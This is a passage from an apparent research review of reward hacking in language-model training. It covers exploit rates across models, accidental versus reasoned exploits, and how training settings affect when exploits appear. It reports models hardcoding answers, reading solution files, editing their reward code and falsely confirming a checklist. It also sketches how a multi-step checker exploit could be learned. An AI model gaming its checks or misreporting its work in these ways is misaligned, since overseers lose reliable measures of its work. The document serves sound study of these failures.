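| 80% | 8.0% | 3.3% |
| 95% | 2.4% | 1.9% |

As the share of tasks a model solves rises from 50% to 80%, its exploit rate falls by about a third for the one-step exploit and rises fourfold for the five-step one. Two studies of the same models could therefore both measure exploitation correctly and disagree on whether more capable models exploit more, if they tested exploits of different lengths. Only the shape of the curve applies to real exploits, because their steps aren't equally hard and the skills that solve a task may differ from those that find a flaw.

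In this example, a small model needs exploits the most. If it still exploits less than a large model, it must be less able or less willing to do so, and by a larger factor than the difference in exploit rates. The 14-billion-parameter model of Beigi and colleagues exploited about eight times as often as the 1.5-billion-parameter one. If the larger model failed half as often when it attempted the task honestly, the combined difference in ability and willingness would be about sixteenfold.

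#### Changing one factor at a time

Thaman's benchmark includes harder versions of its tasks with the same exploits available. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 commands on the harder versions and 12 on the standard ones.

| Model | Task success | Exploit rate, standard jobs | Exploit rate, harder jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
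| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

All 13 models exploited more on the harder jobs, as expected if need matters. If the extra difficulty multiplied each model's need by the same factor and changed nothing else, all the exploit rates would rise by the same factor. V3's rate rose 6.5-fold, while R1-Zero's rose only 1.6-fold. But V3's true rate on the standard jobs could be as high as 2.6%, which would make its increase only 1.5-fold.

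Gabor and colleagues report a small example of the same effect. In nine of their problems, the tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement, so an honest solution was very unlikely to pass. GPT-5, the model behind the Codex agent in this study, wrote expected answers directly into its code on four of the nine. It did so on only 1 of the 145 ordinary problems, 77% of which it solved honestly.

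A model's ability to find an exploit can also change while its need for one stays the same. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, only Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 stopped reading the Wordle solution file as soon as it was harder to reach. Both are far larger and more capable than the small models in most training experiments, so even a strong model's exploit rate can drop to zero when an exploit is harder to find.

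Willingness probably explains most of the difference between o3 and the two Claude 4.5 models. The three models succeed about equally often, and a model that can search a large log can presumably read a nearby file. The o3 example also shows a weakness in the formula, because o3 copied the answers without first failing to find them honestly. Thaman argues that models exploit when exploiting is simpler than honest work, so n should perhaps measure how much longer the honest route is, as well as whether it fails.

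### Rates pooled across models

The survey *EvalSafetyGap* warns against inferring an effect of scale by comparing exploit rates across models, because the models also differ in training, architecture, prompts and tasks. It also advises against combining different kinds of exploit into one rate. Fooling a learned reward model, passing a limited set of tests and tampering with the checker may each vary differently with capability. The survey recommends that researchers report how they identified exploits, whether the model could inspect the tests, and whether the behaviour continued after the loophole was closed.

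In Thaman's figures, the correlation between task success and exploit rate across all 13 models is 0.26, a weak tendency for more successful models to exploit more. Leaving out the two Claude 4.5 models raises it to 0.61, so the pooled trend depends heavily on two models from one company. The survey describes the comparison between the two DeepSeek models as suggestive evidence about one model family, and recommends quoting the ratio together with the two rates.

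A trend across one company's models can also be misleading. Gabor and colleagues found that Anthropic's reasoning models exploited less as they solved more of the problems, but could not rule out that exploitation had only moved to harder tasks. In the toy example, a model that solves 95% of tasks honestly uses a one-step exploit 2.4% of the time. If harder tasks cut its honest success rate to 50% and the exploit stays as easy to find, it uses the exploit about 24% of the time.

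### Exploit rates of recent frontier models

AI companies often test new models on impossible tasks. If no honest solution exists, n is 1 for every model, and only ability and willingness can differ. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the card, gives these rates with and without a prompt that discourages exploits:

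| Impossible task | Model | Exploit rate without the prompt | Exploit rate with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |

Mythos Preview was the more capable model but exploited less in every comparison. Having less need to exploit can't explain this, and a lack of ability is unlikely to, so it was probably less willing. The prompt cut its exploit rate on coding by nearly half without making any exploit harder to carry out.

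The differences on coding may be partly noise. All four rates are multiples of 2.5%, so each could come from as few as 40 attempts. In that case, 45.0% and 37.5% would be only 18 and 15 exploits.

These tests measure how often a finished model uses exploits, which is weak evidence of whether it would discover them during training. A model with a low rate may never have found an exploit, or it may have found many before later training made it less likely to use them. Exploits during training need their own measurements. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's system card from November, discusses these exploits separately from impossible tasks.

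## Whether first exploits arise by accident or by reasoning

A model can produce an exploit by accident while trying to do the task, or it can look for a flaw in its reward and work out how to use it. If most first exploits are accidents, the sampling view explains fairly well why small models rarely find them, and longer runs should produce many of the exploits that shorter runs miss, because an accident only takes enough attempts. If most come from deliberate reasoning, which takes skill, a model that reasons badly may never produce a first exploit for training to reinforce.

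Let r be the share of attempts in which the model reasons about exploiting, d the chance that such an attempt succeeds, and a the chance that any other attempt turns out to be an exploit. Then

exploit rate = (1 − r) × a + r × d

For a small model d is probably low, so accidents should make up more of its exploits. But a capable model that almost never thinks about exploiting would also start with accidents. When models write out their reasoning before answering, researchers can try to tell accidental exploits from reasoned ones.

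### Early exploits in GPT-OSS-20B

In a study of early warning signs in GPT-OSS-20B, EleutherAI researchers had assumed that a reasoning model would usually think about an exploit before writing one. They hoped to detect such thinking while exploits were still rare.

The researchers fine-tuned the model on examples of exploits and tested successive checkpoints on other types of exploit. The test problems contained the usual disguised hints. The main analysis left out two types that poor but honest code often triggers, for example by running too slowly. The researchers then searched the reasoning behind successful exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass".

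| Checkpoint | Overall exploit rate | Exploits searched | Share with no exploit-related word | Median position of the first such word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.30% | 4 | 75% | 99% of the way through |
| 15 | 0.45% | 56 | 62.5% | 74% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 192 | 16.7% | 41% |

Early in training, most exploits followed ordinary reasoning that happened to end in exploitative code. EleutherAI describes these as looking accidental and says exploits began to look deliberate only later. Three out of four exploits is too small a sample to show much, since the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The fall in that share from 35 of 56 to 32 of 192 is much too large to be chance if the exploits are independent, though some may come from repeated attempts at the same problem.

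Multiplying these shares by the overall exploit rates shows roughly how each kind grew. Exploits without an exploit-related word rose from about 0.2% of outputs to 1.1%, and those with one rose from less than 0.1% to 5.5%. Both kinds became more common, so the deliberate-looking exploits didn't replace the others. But the deliberate-looking ones increased by a factor about fifteen times as large.

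At the first checkpoint, the model produced only two exploits in about 10,000 attempts. One relied on a checker that gives the expected answer to any function that accepts certain extra arguments. The other relied on a checker that skips all the tests if the code contains a particular phrase, even in a comment. A model could write either exploit by mistaking part of the hint for an instruction and following it. Such mistakes would be rarer without hints, so the study probably overstates how often an unaided model would produce these exploits by accident.

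Four other types didn't appear until checkpoint 25 or later. In three of them, the code has to extract the expected answers by inspecting the functions that called it, tracing the program as it runs, or importing a helper module. A model seems unlikely to do any of these by accident. The fourth only requires a validation function that approves everything, which was one of the most common exploits for Qwen3-8B, so complexity can't fully explain the late appearances.

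### Why importance sampling missed the early exploits

The word search was a follow-up to importance sampling, which had failed. Measuring an exploit rate of one in a million directly takes millions of attempts. Importance sampling is meant to require fewer, by starting the model on reasoning that is likely to lead to an exploit and then correcting for how rarely the model would have started that way by itself.

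Let y be the first few words of the reasoning, p(y) the probability that the model would write them, and q(y) the probability that the sampling procedure supplies them. E is 1 if an attempt ends in an exploit and 0 if it doesn't. With m attempts at a problem,

estimated exploit rate = (1/m) × Σ Eᵢ × p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ)

If the procedure supplies an opening 1,000 times as often as the model would write it, each exploit that follows counts as one-thousandth of an exploit. The estimate would be exact with unlimited samples, provided the procedure has some chance of supplying each opening the model might write.

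To get natural-sounding openings, EleutherAI trained another copy of GPT-OSS-20B to answer with exploits, without reasoning, then let it reason before answering. It still exploited about 34% of the time, and an intention to exploit usually appeared in its reasoning, often within the first four words. The researchers used the beginnings of this reasoning as openings for the model under study.

The openings made the model exploit more often. At the first checkpoint, it exploited in 4.1% of attempts with a five-word opening and 18.6% with a 100-word opening, compared with 0.03% with no opening. This supports the inclination view, since the model was evidently able to carry out exploits that it almost never attempted on its own.

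The early estimates were still too low by two to five orders of magnitude. At the first checkpoint, the method estimated a rate of 0.0000003%, while the measured rate was 0.029%. By checkpoint 44 the estimate was within a factor of six, but some later estimates put the probability above 100%, which shows how noisy the method was.

Accidental exploits could cause such an underestimate. Suppose a model begins with exploit-minded reasoning once in ten million attempts, and half of those attempts end in an exploit, while its ordinary reasoning ends in an exploit once in 5,000 attempts. Its exploit rate is about 0.02%. A procedure that samples only exploit-minded openings would estimate 0.000005%, which is 4,000 times too low, because it misses the exploits that arise from ordinary reasoning, which are nearly all of them.

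EleutherAI gives essentially this explanation. But the underestimate isn't independent proof that the exploits were accidental, and the word search is better evidence. A model can express the same plan in many ways, so the procedure could also have missed the wordings this model was most likely to use.

The estimates rose fastest for the exploits that later became common. Their trend over the first two or three checkpoints separated all six cases in which the exploit rate later passed 10% from all ten in which it didn't. This suggests that exploit-minded reasoning was already becoming more likely while most exploits still looked accidental. The test was easy, though, because eight of the ten cases that didn't pass 10% came from models trained on other kinds of data.

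EleutherAI used supervised fine-tuning in these experiments instead of reinforcement learning, partly because it allowed more experiments and gave a more predictable learning curve. The model learned from exploits prepared in advance, so any it found by accident had no effect on its training. The study therefore shows how the model's reasoning changed as it learned to exploit, but not whether accidental exploits can start that process.

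### Exploits that the reasoning doesn't mention

A model may also exploit deliberately without writing any of the search terms. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) calls it implicit reward hacking when a plausible but made-up line of reasoning hides the exploit. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models often reveal exploits that take several steps of reasoning and a lot of exploration, but frequently don't mention more direct ones. This weakens the evidence for the accident theory, because the earliest exploits in GPT-OSS-20B were mostly simpler ones, which a model may leave unmentioned even when it exploits deliberately.

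How openly models discuss exploits also depends on the model family. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that, after being seeded with synthetic documents, two Qwen models concealed about 30% of their exploits, while Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B concealed nearly 100%. Yudelson and Ivanov found that GPT-OSS-120B usually wrote something like "let's cheat" before exploiting, while Kimi K2.5 didn't. If the smaller GPT-OSS model is similarly open, the absence of such language before an exploit is better evidence of an accident than it would be for Kimi or Llama. But GPT-OSS-20B could still have exploited deliberately from the start and only learned to talk about it during fine-tuning.

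The run_tests() experiment avoids some of this uncertainty because Qwen3-4B wrote no reasoning before its answers. It found the exploit anyway, so written reasoning isn't necessary for an exploit of that difficulty. The model could still have planned internally.

### Reflection on failed attempts

The best early evidence for discovery by reasoning comes from an experiment that involved no training. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini a series of tasks in which only an exploit earned the full reward. In one task, a user asks the model to confirm that everything on a checklist for an expensive training run is done, but some items that were the model's own responsibility are incomplete. The model earns 1 for saying the list is complete and −1 for any other answer.

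GPT-4o mini never used the exploit in 10,240 independent attempts. The researchers then showed the model its score after each failure, asked it to reflect on how to do better, and had it try again with all of this still in its context. GPT-4o mini found the exploit in about 2% of 512 sequences of these attempts. GPT-4o used it in 0.2% of single attempts. With reflection, GPT-4o found it more often than GPT-4o mini and after fewer rounds. The most successful of the four models tested reached 97% with reflection.

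Extra attempts can't account for this. Zero exploits in 10,240 attempts puts the rate for a single attempt below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. At that rate, even if all 512 sequences had used ten attempts each, we would expect at most about 1.5 exploits, but about ten sequences (2%) had one. Something in the earlier attempts raised the model's chance of exploiting.

Reasoning wasn't the only change, because the model also saw from its score that an honest answer had failed. Letting the model see its score and try again without reflecting would help separate the two effects. The successes weren't all deliberate. Some written plans were openly deceptive, but in other cases the model misunderstood the situation and tried to complete the missing items, although the prompt said it was too late.

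Reflection helped with an exploit that takes one false statement, but not with one that requires finding and changing the reward code. In the hardest task, the model could edit the code that computed its own reward, and a separate test checked for tampering. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o mini edited that code through reflection alone. A small model that reflects less well would presumably benefit even less from it.

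McKee-Reid and colleagues also tested whether training could reinforce exploits found through reflection. They fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on its own successful exploits over a series of tasks. In three runs the model could reflect while producing the exploits, and in three it couldn't, with the same budget of output tokens. Two of the runs without reflection and one with it stopped early because the model had found fewer than ten exploits on a task. In two of the runs with reflection, but none without, the model later edited its reward function in rare cases on a task it had never trained on. Three runs of each kind are too few to establish a difference, but they show how an exploit found by reasoning could enter training.

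### The first exploit in a series of games

The ten-game Wordle runs in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* resemble these experiments, except that the models could also win honestly. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 such runs, and often found the solution file only after several games. They could look through the files without using up any guesses. The other two models in the study, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5, never exploited the game in this setting.

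The researchers think the exploits were mostly deliberate, since models repeated them and sometimes described them as cheating. But repetition is weak evidence that the first exploit was deliberate, because a model that opens the solution file by chance can later return to it on purpose. The software also counts opening the file as an exploit whatever the reason, and the researchers acknowledge that a model might open it out of curiosity.

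Some of the published reasoning falls between accident and planning. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked through the files for hints, found one named as the solution and used it immediately. In another, it read the game's source code and noticed that the program completes guesses shorter than five letters with letters from the secret word. It then planned to submit a single letter to reveal the rest. The researchers point out that a weaker model might trigger a bug like this by accident, for example by submitting a word that is too short.

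### From accident to deliberate use

These results are compatible if exploits first occur by chance, reinforcement makes them more common, and explicit reasoning about them develops later. When GRPO reinforces a lucky exploit, it also reinforces the reasoning before it, which shows no intent to exploit. As exploits become more common, the model has more chances to describe them. Once some rollouts mention the flaw, they should gain an advantage, because exploiting it on purpose is more reliable than doing so by accident. At GPT-OSS-20B's first checkpoint, with d at 4.1%, about 0.7% of attempts would have had to begin with exploit-minded reasoning to produce as many exploits as the model actually wrote. With d at 18.6%, about 0.16% would have been enough.

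Real reinforcement learning offers some support for this order. The larger model that Beigi and colleagues trained treated 82% of a fixed set of exploits as correct solutions at step 40 but only 14% at step 200. But it could explain exploits long before it used them regularly. In GPT-OSS-20B, five in six exploits already contained an exploit-related word when the overall exploit rate was under 7%. So reasoning seems to come after the first exploits but before they become common, and may drive their rise from a few percent of outputs to most of them.

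A simulation in *SimHack* suggests that one can predict when exploits will take over a model's outputs without modeling its reasoning. The simulation tracks only how often the model produces a correct solution, an exploit or something else on each problem, using estimates from earlier runs of how samples of each kind change those frequencies. The researchers fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict when exploits would make up half the outputs of a 4-billion-parameter model under eight other training recipes. Its median prediction was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five actual runs of the same recipe. This is what one would expect if reinforcement of sampled exploits drives the process, but the estimates from earlier runs would also include any effect of reasoning in those runs.

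The claim that accidental exploits come before reasoned ones would be wrong if the earliest rewarded exploits in unaided training usually followed an explicit plan. Testing this requires reading perhaps the first hundred such exploits from several runs, on problems without hints. Some of these records may already exist, since Golechha and colleagues logged exploit-related words in the reasoning throughout reinforcement learning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tracked exploits and mentions of them while models learned to repair code. With training methods meant to make the written reasoning reflect what determines the answer, mentions rose sharply just as the model began to use a table of stored answers. But averages over a whole training step can't show whether the mention or the exploit came first in the earliest cases.

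A stronger test would change what the model learns from. Researchers could remove every early exploit that lacks a plan from the updates in one set of runs, and every early exploit that has a plan in another. If accidents start the process, removing the unplanned exploits should delay takeover more. If only removing the planned ones delays it, the accidents didn't matter. The claim that accidents come first would also fail for a complicated exploit, such as swapping the checker's inputs for ones with known answers, if a model found it in unaided training before using a simpler one, because a model would hardly ever write such an exploit by chance.

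## How training settings and task design affect when an exploit is found

The same model can start exploiting within 100 steps under one set of training settings and not at all under another. Some settings change how often rollouts contain an exploit, while others change how strongly each update reinforces it or how much reward honest solutions earn by comparison. Researchers have directly tested the effects of task difficulty, problem order, learning rate and the number of rollouts. The argument that sampling temperature and clipping also matter is based mostly on arithmetic and common practice.

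### How widely the model samples

Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At temperature T, the sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a model chooses between an ordinary token with a probability of 99% and one that begins an exploit, with a probability of 1%. At a temperature of 0.7, the 1% falls to about 0.14%, and at 1.3 it rises to about 2.8%. Compared with a temperature of 1, an exploit that needs three such choices would appear about 360 times less often at 0.7 and 23 times more often at 1.3. But a high temperature also adds mistakes to the rest of the program, so an exploit that needs a lot of correct code might not appear more often.

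The *SimHack* runs used a temperature of 0.7, and the 95% cut-off mentioned earlier would remove the 1% token in this example. Lyu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 without a cut-off. Neither study tried other temperatures, so these figures are calculated and don't measure an effect on onset.

Another common way to encourage exploration is an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for varying its token choices. When Çağatan and Zhao added a small one, their models settled on the same exploits as before, and a bonus ten times larger made the outputs incoherent. The bonus also didn't lead the models to a full lap in the boat grid, which takes many correct moves in a row. It may be equally unhelpful for finding exploits that take many steps. In the grid with the absent supervisor, a prompt asking the model to question the obvious move only delayed the exploit.

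A larger group is more likely to contain a rare exploit, and the update gives a lone success in it more weight. By the earlier formula, √(G − 1), that success has an advantage of 2.6 in a group of 8 and 7.9 in a group of 64. But the earlier comparison of *SimHack* with Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues favours more total rollouts rather than larger groups as such.

### Clipping and the KL penalty

*GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) writes out the quantity that GRPO maximises. For each token it is

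min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A] − βK

Here A is the advantage, and ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. The clip function holds ρ between the two limits. K measures drift from the starting model, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty.

When A is positive, the first term stops growing once ρ reaches 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, raising a token's probability from 1% to more than 1.2% doesn't increase this term any further in that round, but a token at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit. The upper limit therefore mainly holds back rare tokens, which is why some researchers raise it. Lyu and colleagues used 0.28 for the upper limit and 0.2 for the lower one. If the limits were strict, a token would need at least 22 rounds to go from 1% to 50% with an upper limit of 0.2, and at least 16 with 0.28. But if the procedure makes only one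 update per batch, ρ is still 1 when it computes the update, so clipping has no effect. Lyu and colleagues didn't compare different limits, so their results don't show how much clipping delays an exploit.

There is a precise theory of what the KL penalty does, though real training departs from it. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, start from a known result about the best possible model under such a penalty:

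new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(reward / β)

When an exploit and an honest solution earn the same reward, training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio on any one problem stays constant. If a model starts with honest solutions in 20% of outputs and exploits in 0.1%, exploits will always make up 1 in 201 of the rewarded outputs. On a problem the model never solves honestly, all rewarded outputs are exploits.

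The formula also gives the penalty strength needed to suppress a rare exploit. If an exploit starts as one in a million outputs and nothing else earns a reward, it makes up half of the outputs at the optimum when β is about 0.07. *SimHack* used a default β of 0.001, which is too weak to keep the exploit rare, setting aside GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The exploit would instead stay rare because the model hardly ever samples it.

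*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports more reward hacking when the penalty was small, with the model giving shorter answers and less complete reasoning. A larger reward for the required format countered this. A model can drift into short answers gradually, so the comparison provides little evidence about exploits that earn no reward until they are complete.

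### Which flaw in a judge a model exploits first

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the planted patterns of Lyu and colleagues provide the best-controlled evidence on task difficulty. Before each run, the researchers calculated each pattern's exposure:

exposure = rollouts per step × share of outputs with the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

With 256 rollouts per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of rollouts and that the judge accepts 60% of the time is rewarded about 6 times per step.

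Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and each time the pattern with the highest exposure came first. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have predicted the correct pattern in six of those runs, and frequency alone in two. In six more runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, one more frequent and the other more acceptable to the judge, and the pattern with the higher exposure came first every time. When they blocked one pattern with a rule, exposure correctly predicted which pattern would replace it in three of four runs.

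A control run without planting produced only 5 relevant responses in 76,800 rollouts and no exploitation, although its judge accepts a lone curly bracket on 63% of problems. In the main runs, every pattern that came first had been rewarded at least 234 times before onset. At the control run's rate of 5 responses per 300 steps, reaching 234 would take about 14,000 steps, even if the judge accepted every response.

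The main runs also included 12 pairs that differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy. Before training, the model solved 17% of the hard problems and 76% of the easy ones. In seven pairs a pattern took hold only on the hard problems, and in the other five none did on either set. A second score explains why. If p is the share of outputs with the pattern, a the rate at which the judge accepts it, and q the rate at which the judge accepts the model's outputs overall, then

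expected push = p × (a − q) / √(q(1 − q))

For a pattern with an acceptance rate of 60%, the push is 1.0 × p when q is 20%, roughly the rate on hard problems, and −0.08 × p when q is 64%, roughly the rate on easy ones. The same pattern at the same frequency would therefore spread on the hard problems and slowly disappear on the easy ones. The two problem sets also came from different sources, which may explain some of the difference, but Wong and colleagues found a similar effect of difficulty with run_tests().

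A pattern's initial exposure doesn't predict what happens after the first takeover. In three runs with two planted patterns, the second replaced the first by step 300, although its initial exposure was only 0.89 to 1.46, lower than that of any pattern that took hold in the main runs. Once the first pattern filled most groups, the average reward rose to that pattern's acceptance rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepted more often could still spread.

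### Onsets from step 68 to step 478

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studied training in which a language model scores written answers against a list of criteria. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on an instruction-following dataset, VerInstruct, and a medical one, HealthBench. One judge scored the quality of each answer, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a particular feature, such as certain words or self-praise. The researchers considered reward hacking to have begun when there was a clear gap between the total reward and the quality score and top-scoring answers frequently used the feature. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most common result.

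To explain the timing, the researchers measured how strongly each feature was associated with good answers during the first 60 steps, before any onset. Their measure, the odds ratio, is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a poor one does. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in poor answers.

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset step |
|---|---|---|---|
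| HealthBench | Friendly closing | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | Friendly closing | – | None |
| HealthBench | Three-part format | – | None |

The models took longest to exploit features associated with poor answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the real task reinforces features that often appear in good answers, making them more common before the bonus has much effect. Similarly, rewarding correct solutions that contain an unnecessary `run_tests()` call can make that call more common.

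The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is about −0.83, but with six data points a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The effect also looks too small to explain the whole delay. Suppose that a good answer is worth one point and that half of the answers without the feature are good. With an odds ratio of 0.53, about 35% of answers with the feature are good, so using the feature loses 0.15 points on average and gains 0.5. The net gain is 0.35, compared with about 0.5 for a feature with an odds ratio of 1.02. These net gains differ by a factor of about 1.5, while the onsets differ sevenfold. Some of the remaining difference is probably due to how often the model used each feature at the start, which the comparison doesn't hold constant. Wang and colleagues attribute the two runs without an onset to the rarity of the feature in that kind of answer.

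They also tried bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 in two of the settings. A larger bonus led to earlier onset, which moved from step 133 to step 70 for particular words on HealthBench and from step 316 to step 262 for the format on VerInstruct. They conclude that the relation between odds ratio and onset holds at every bonus size, but their figures for this pair don't support that. With a bonus of 0.3, the format had the higher odds ratio, 0.88 against 0.79, and still took more than twice as long. With a bonus of 1.0, the exploit with the higher odds ratio also took longer.

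The format may have taken longer because it was harder to write. When simply asked for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the format 66% of the time and each of the other three at least 95% of the time. During training, the format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of outputs, whatever the bonus, while the use of particular words on HealthBench rose from 20% to 60% in fewer than 30 steps. A feature that spreads as slowly as the format also reaches any onset threshold later, and the format's estimated onset ranged from step 301 to step 443, depending on the thresholds.

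The length of a run also affects whether exploitation is seen. In these results, it would have appeared in three of the eight settings within 300 steps, the length Lyu and colleagues used, and in six within 500 steps.

### Predicting onset from the full recipe

*SimHack* treats onset as a result of the whole training recipe: the starting model, the problems and their order, the learning rate, and the number of rollouts per problem. Its runs covered 33 recipes. A higher starting exploit rate didn't always mean an earlier onset, and the same starting model reached onset at very different times under different recipes.

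The simulation described earlier also ranked eight new recipes well, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual onsets. Estimates from five real runs of each recipe had a correlation of only 0.67, because onset varies so much by chance. For one ordering of the problems, the estimate from five runs was off by 45% on average. Comparing two recipes with one run each therefore gives weak evidence, and many of the keyword results from Prime Intellect are comparisons of this kind.

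The learning rate seems to have a large effect on when an exploit is found. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, less than half the usual rate, most runs probably never reached onset. The researchers recorded the last step as the onset for such runs, which would explain why the simulation and the five-run estimates both had zero error on this recipe.

The order of the problems also affects when onset occurs. Many developers start with easy problems, but this led to earlier onset than many other orderings. The researchers suggest that it leaves the hard problems together at the end, where few honest solutions compete with an exploit. They used the simulation to choose four other orderings and then ran them. Onset came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orderings, and the models solved slightly more problems honestly before onset. All of these orderings used the same problems, so this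 is good evidence that order alone can roughly double the time to onset.

The simulation can also estimate how much an exploit on one problem spreads to others. In the environment that rewarded passing the examples in the prompt, a grid-colouring problem had the strongest effect. A typical exploit returned the stored answers to three examples and zero for everything else, a method that a model could use on almost any problem.

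### Exploits that work on many problems

Base rates predicted discovery of exploits in other studies, but *SimHack* reports that the starting rate doesn't determine when exploitation begins. A controlled experiment by Li and colleagues helps explain how both can be true. They trained a very small model, with about 100,000 parameters, on 64 multiplication problems. The checker always accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer to each problem, but the researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

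Before training, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong. When each accepted wrong answer worked on only one problem, training cut this share to 2.5%. When one wrong answer worked on all 64 problems, the average share rose to 16%, although the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%. At the next higher learning rate, the average rose by 60 percentage points, and the share rose in all ten runs.

The number of problems that accept the same wrong answer affects when a model finds the exploit, because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. Training on a problem that accepts the answer makes the model more likely to give it on all problems, and training on one that rejects it makes the model less likely to. In an experiment that gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems that shared a wrong answer made almost no difference.

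The run_tests() exploit works on every problem, so each success makes the model more likely to use it on the next one. In EleutherAI's collection of 26 exploit types, a method that earns the reward on one problem fails on most others, and those failures make the model less likely to try it again. Training could therefore reinforce one exploit much more than another with the same base rate. This difference in task design may also partly explain why GPT-OSS-120B learned to exploit in one set of environments and not in another.

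Base rates predict the order of discovery well when little else differs. Prime Intellect's keywords all earned the same bonus on every prompt. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, patterns competed within one run, under the same settings and on the same problems, but predicting their order also required the judge's acceptance rate. *SimHack* compares different recipes and models, so the competition from honest work and the strength of each update also vary. The base rate matters in all of these studies because an exploit that never appears can't spread, but it is only one of several factors that determine how fast an exploit spreads.

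### Whether training can go beyond what the starting model samples

Can reinforcement learning lead a model to an exploit that it practically never produces before training? Researchers have debated the same question about legitimate reasoning, mostly using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the main 2025 papers. Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can make correct answers more frequent while narrowing the set of problems a model can solve at all. Wu and Choi argued that standard training can't reach an output whose starting probability is zero, and that limited sampling can lose rare correct answers. By contrast, *ProRL* reported that long training kept extending what a model could solve on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar problems, though progress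 stalled on others.

A recent reply, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), supports the sceptics. It examined 29 mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training, when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after training. With 64 samples per problem, the starting model solved all 29. But a single sample was already correct 23.5% of the time on average, so the result is weak evidence about answers that appear once in a million attempts. In the same study, training seemed to level off, but another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41%. The researchers accept that long training can add modest new reasoning ability.

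*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) suggests that training can extend what a model is able to do. The researchers drew many samples from a model to find problems at the edge of its ability, then gave it a little guidance from a teacher on a few of them. Groups of samples that had contained only failures began to include some successes, which GRPO could reinforce. This improved pass@256 more consistently than ordinary training did. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly proposes that training mostly sharpens what a model already does well but may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its ability.

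Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) considers a problem within a model's boundary if unlimited sampling would eventually solve it. But unless the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens, this boundary already includes every answer the model could write, so training could never expand it. The practical question is whether training can make an answer common when the starting model wouldn't produce it in any feasible number of samples.

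Training can lead a model to an exploit that it almost never produces at the start, if there is a path of intermediate behaviours that the model does sample and that earn more reward than the alternatives. Each update reinforces only what the current model produces, but it also changes the model, so after enough updates the model may produce the exploit regularly. Without such a path, the model has to sample the whole exploit by chance.

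### An exploit with three steps

The exploit in the earlier example needs three independent steps, each with a 1% chance of success. It appears on average in one in a million rollouts, so a run of 51,200 rollouts has about a 5% chance of containing it.

If each completed step earns part of the reward, learning no longer depends on such a rare event. The first step appears in about 1% of rollouts, so GRPO can reinforce it almost immediately. Once the model gets that step right half of the time, the first two steps appear together in 0.5% of rollouts. When the second step also reaches 50%, the whole exploit appears in 0.25% of rollouts. If the time each stage takes is inversely proportional to these rates, and we scale it from Qwen3-4B's run_tests() result, the three stages would take roughly 8, 16 and 32 training steps, compared with about 81,000 without partial reward.

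A curriculum can do the same without partial reward. Early problems could start with the first two steps already done, for example with the checker's code in the prompt and its weakness marked. The model would only have to complete the last step, which it gets right 1% of the time. Later problems would leave two steps to complete, and then all three.

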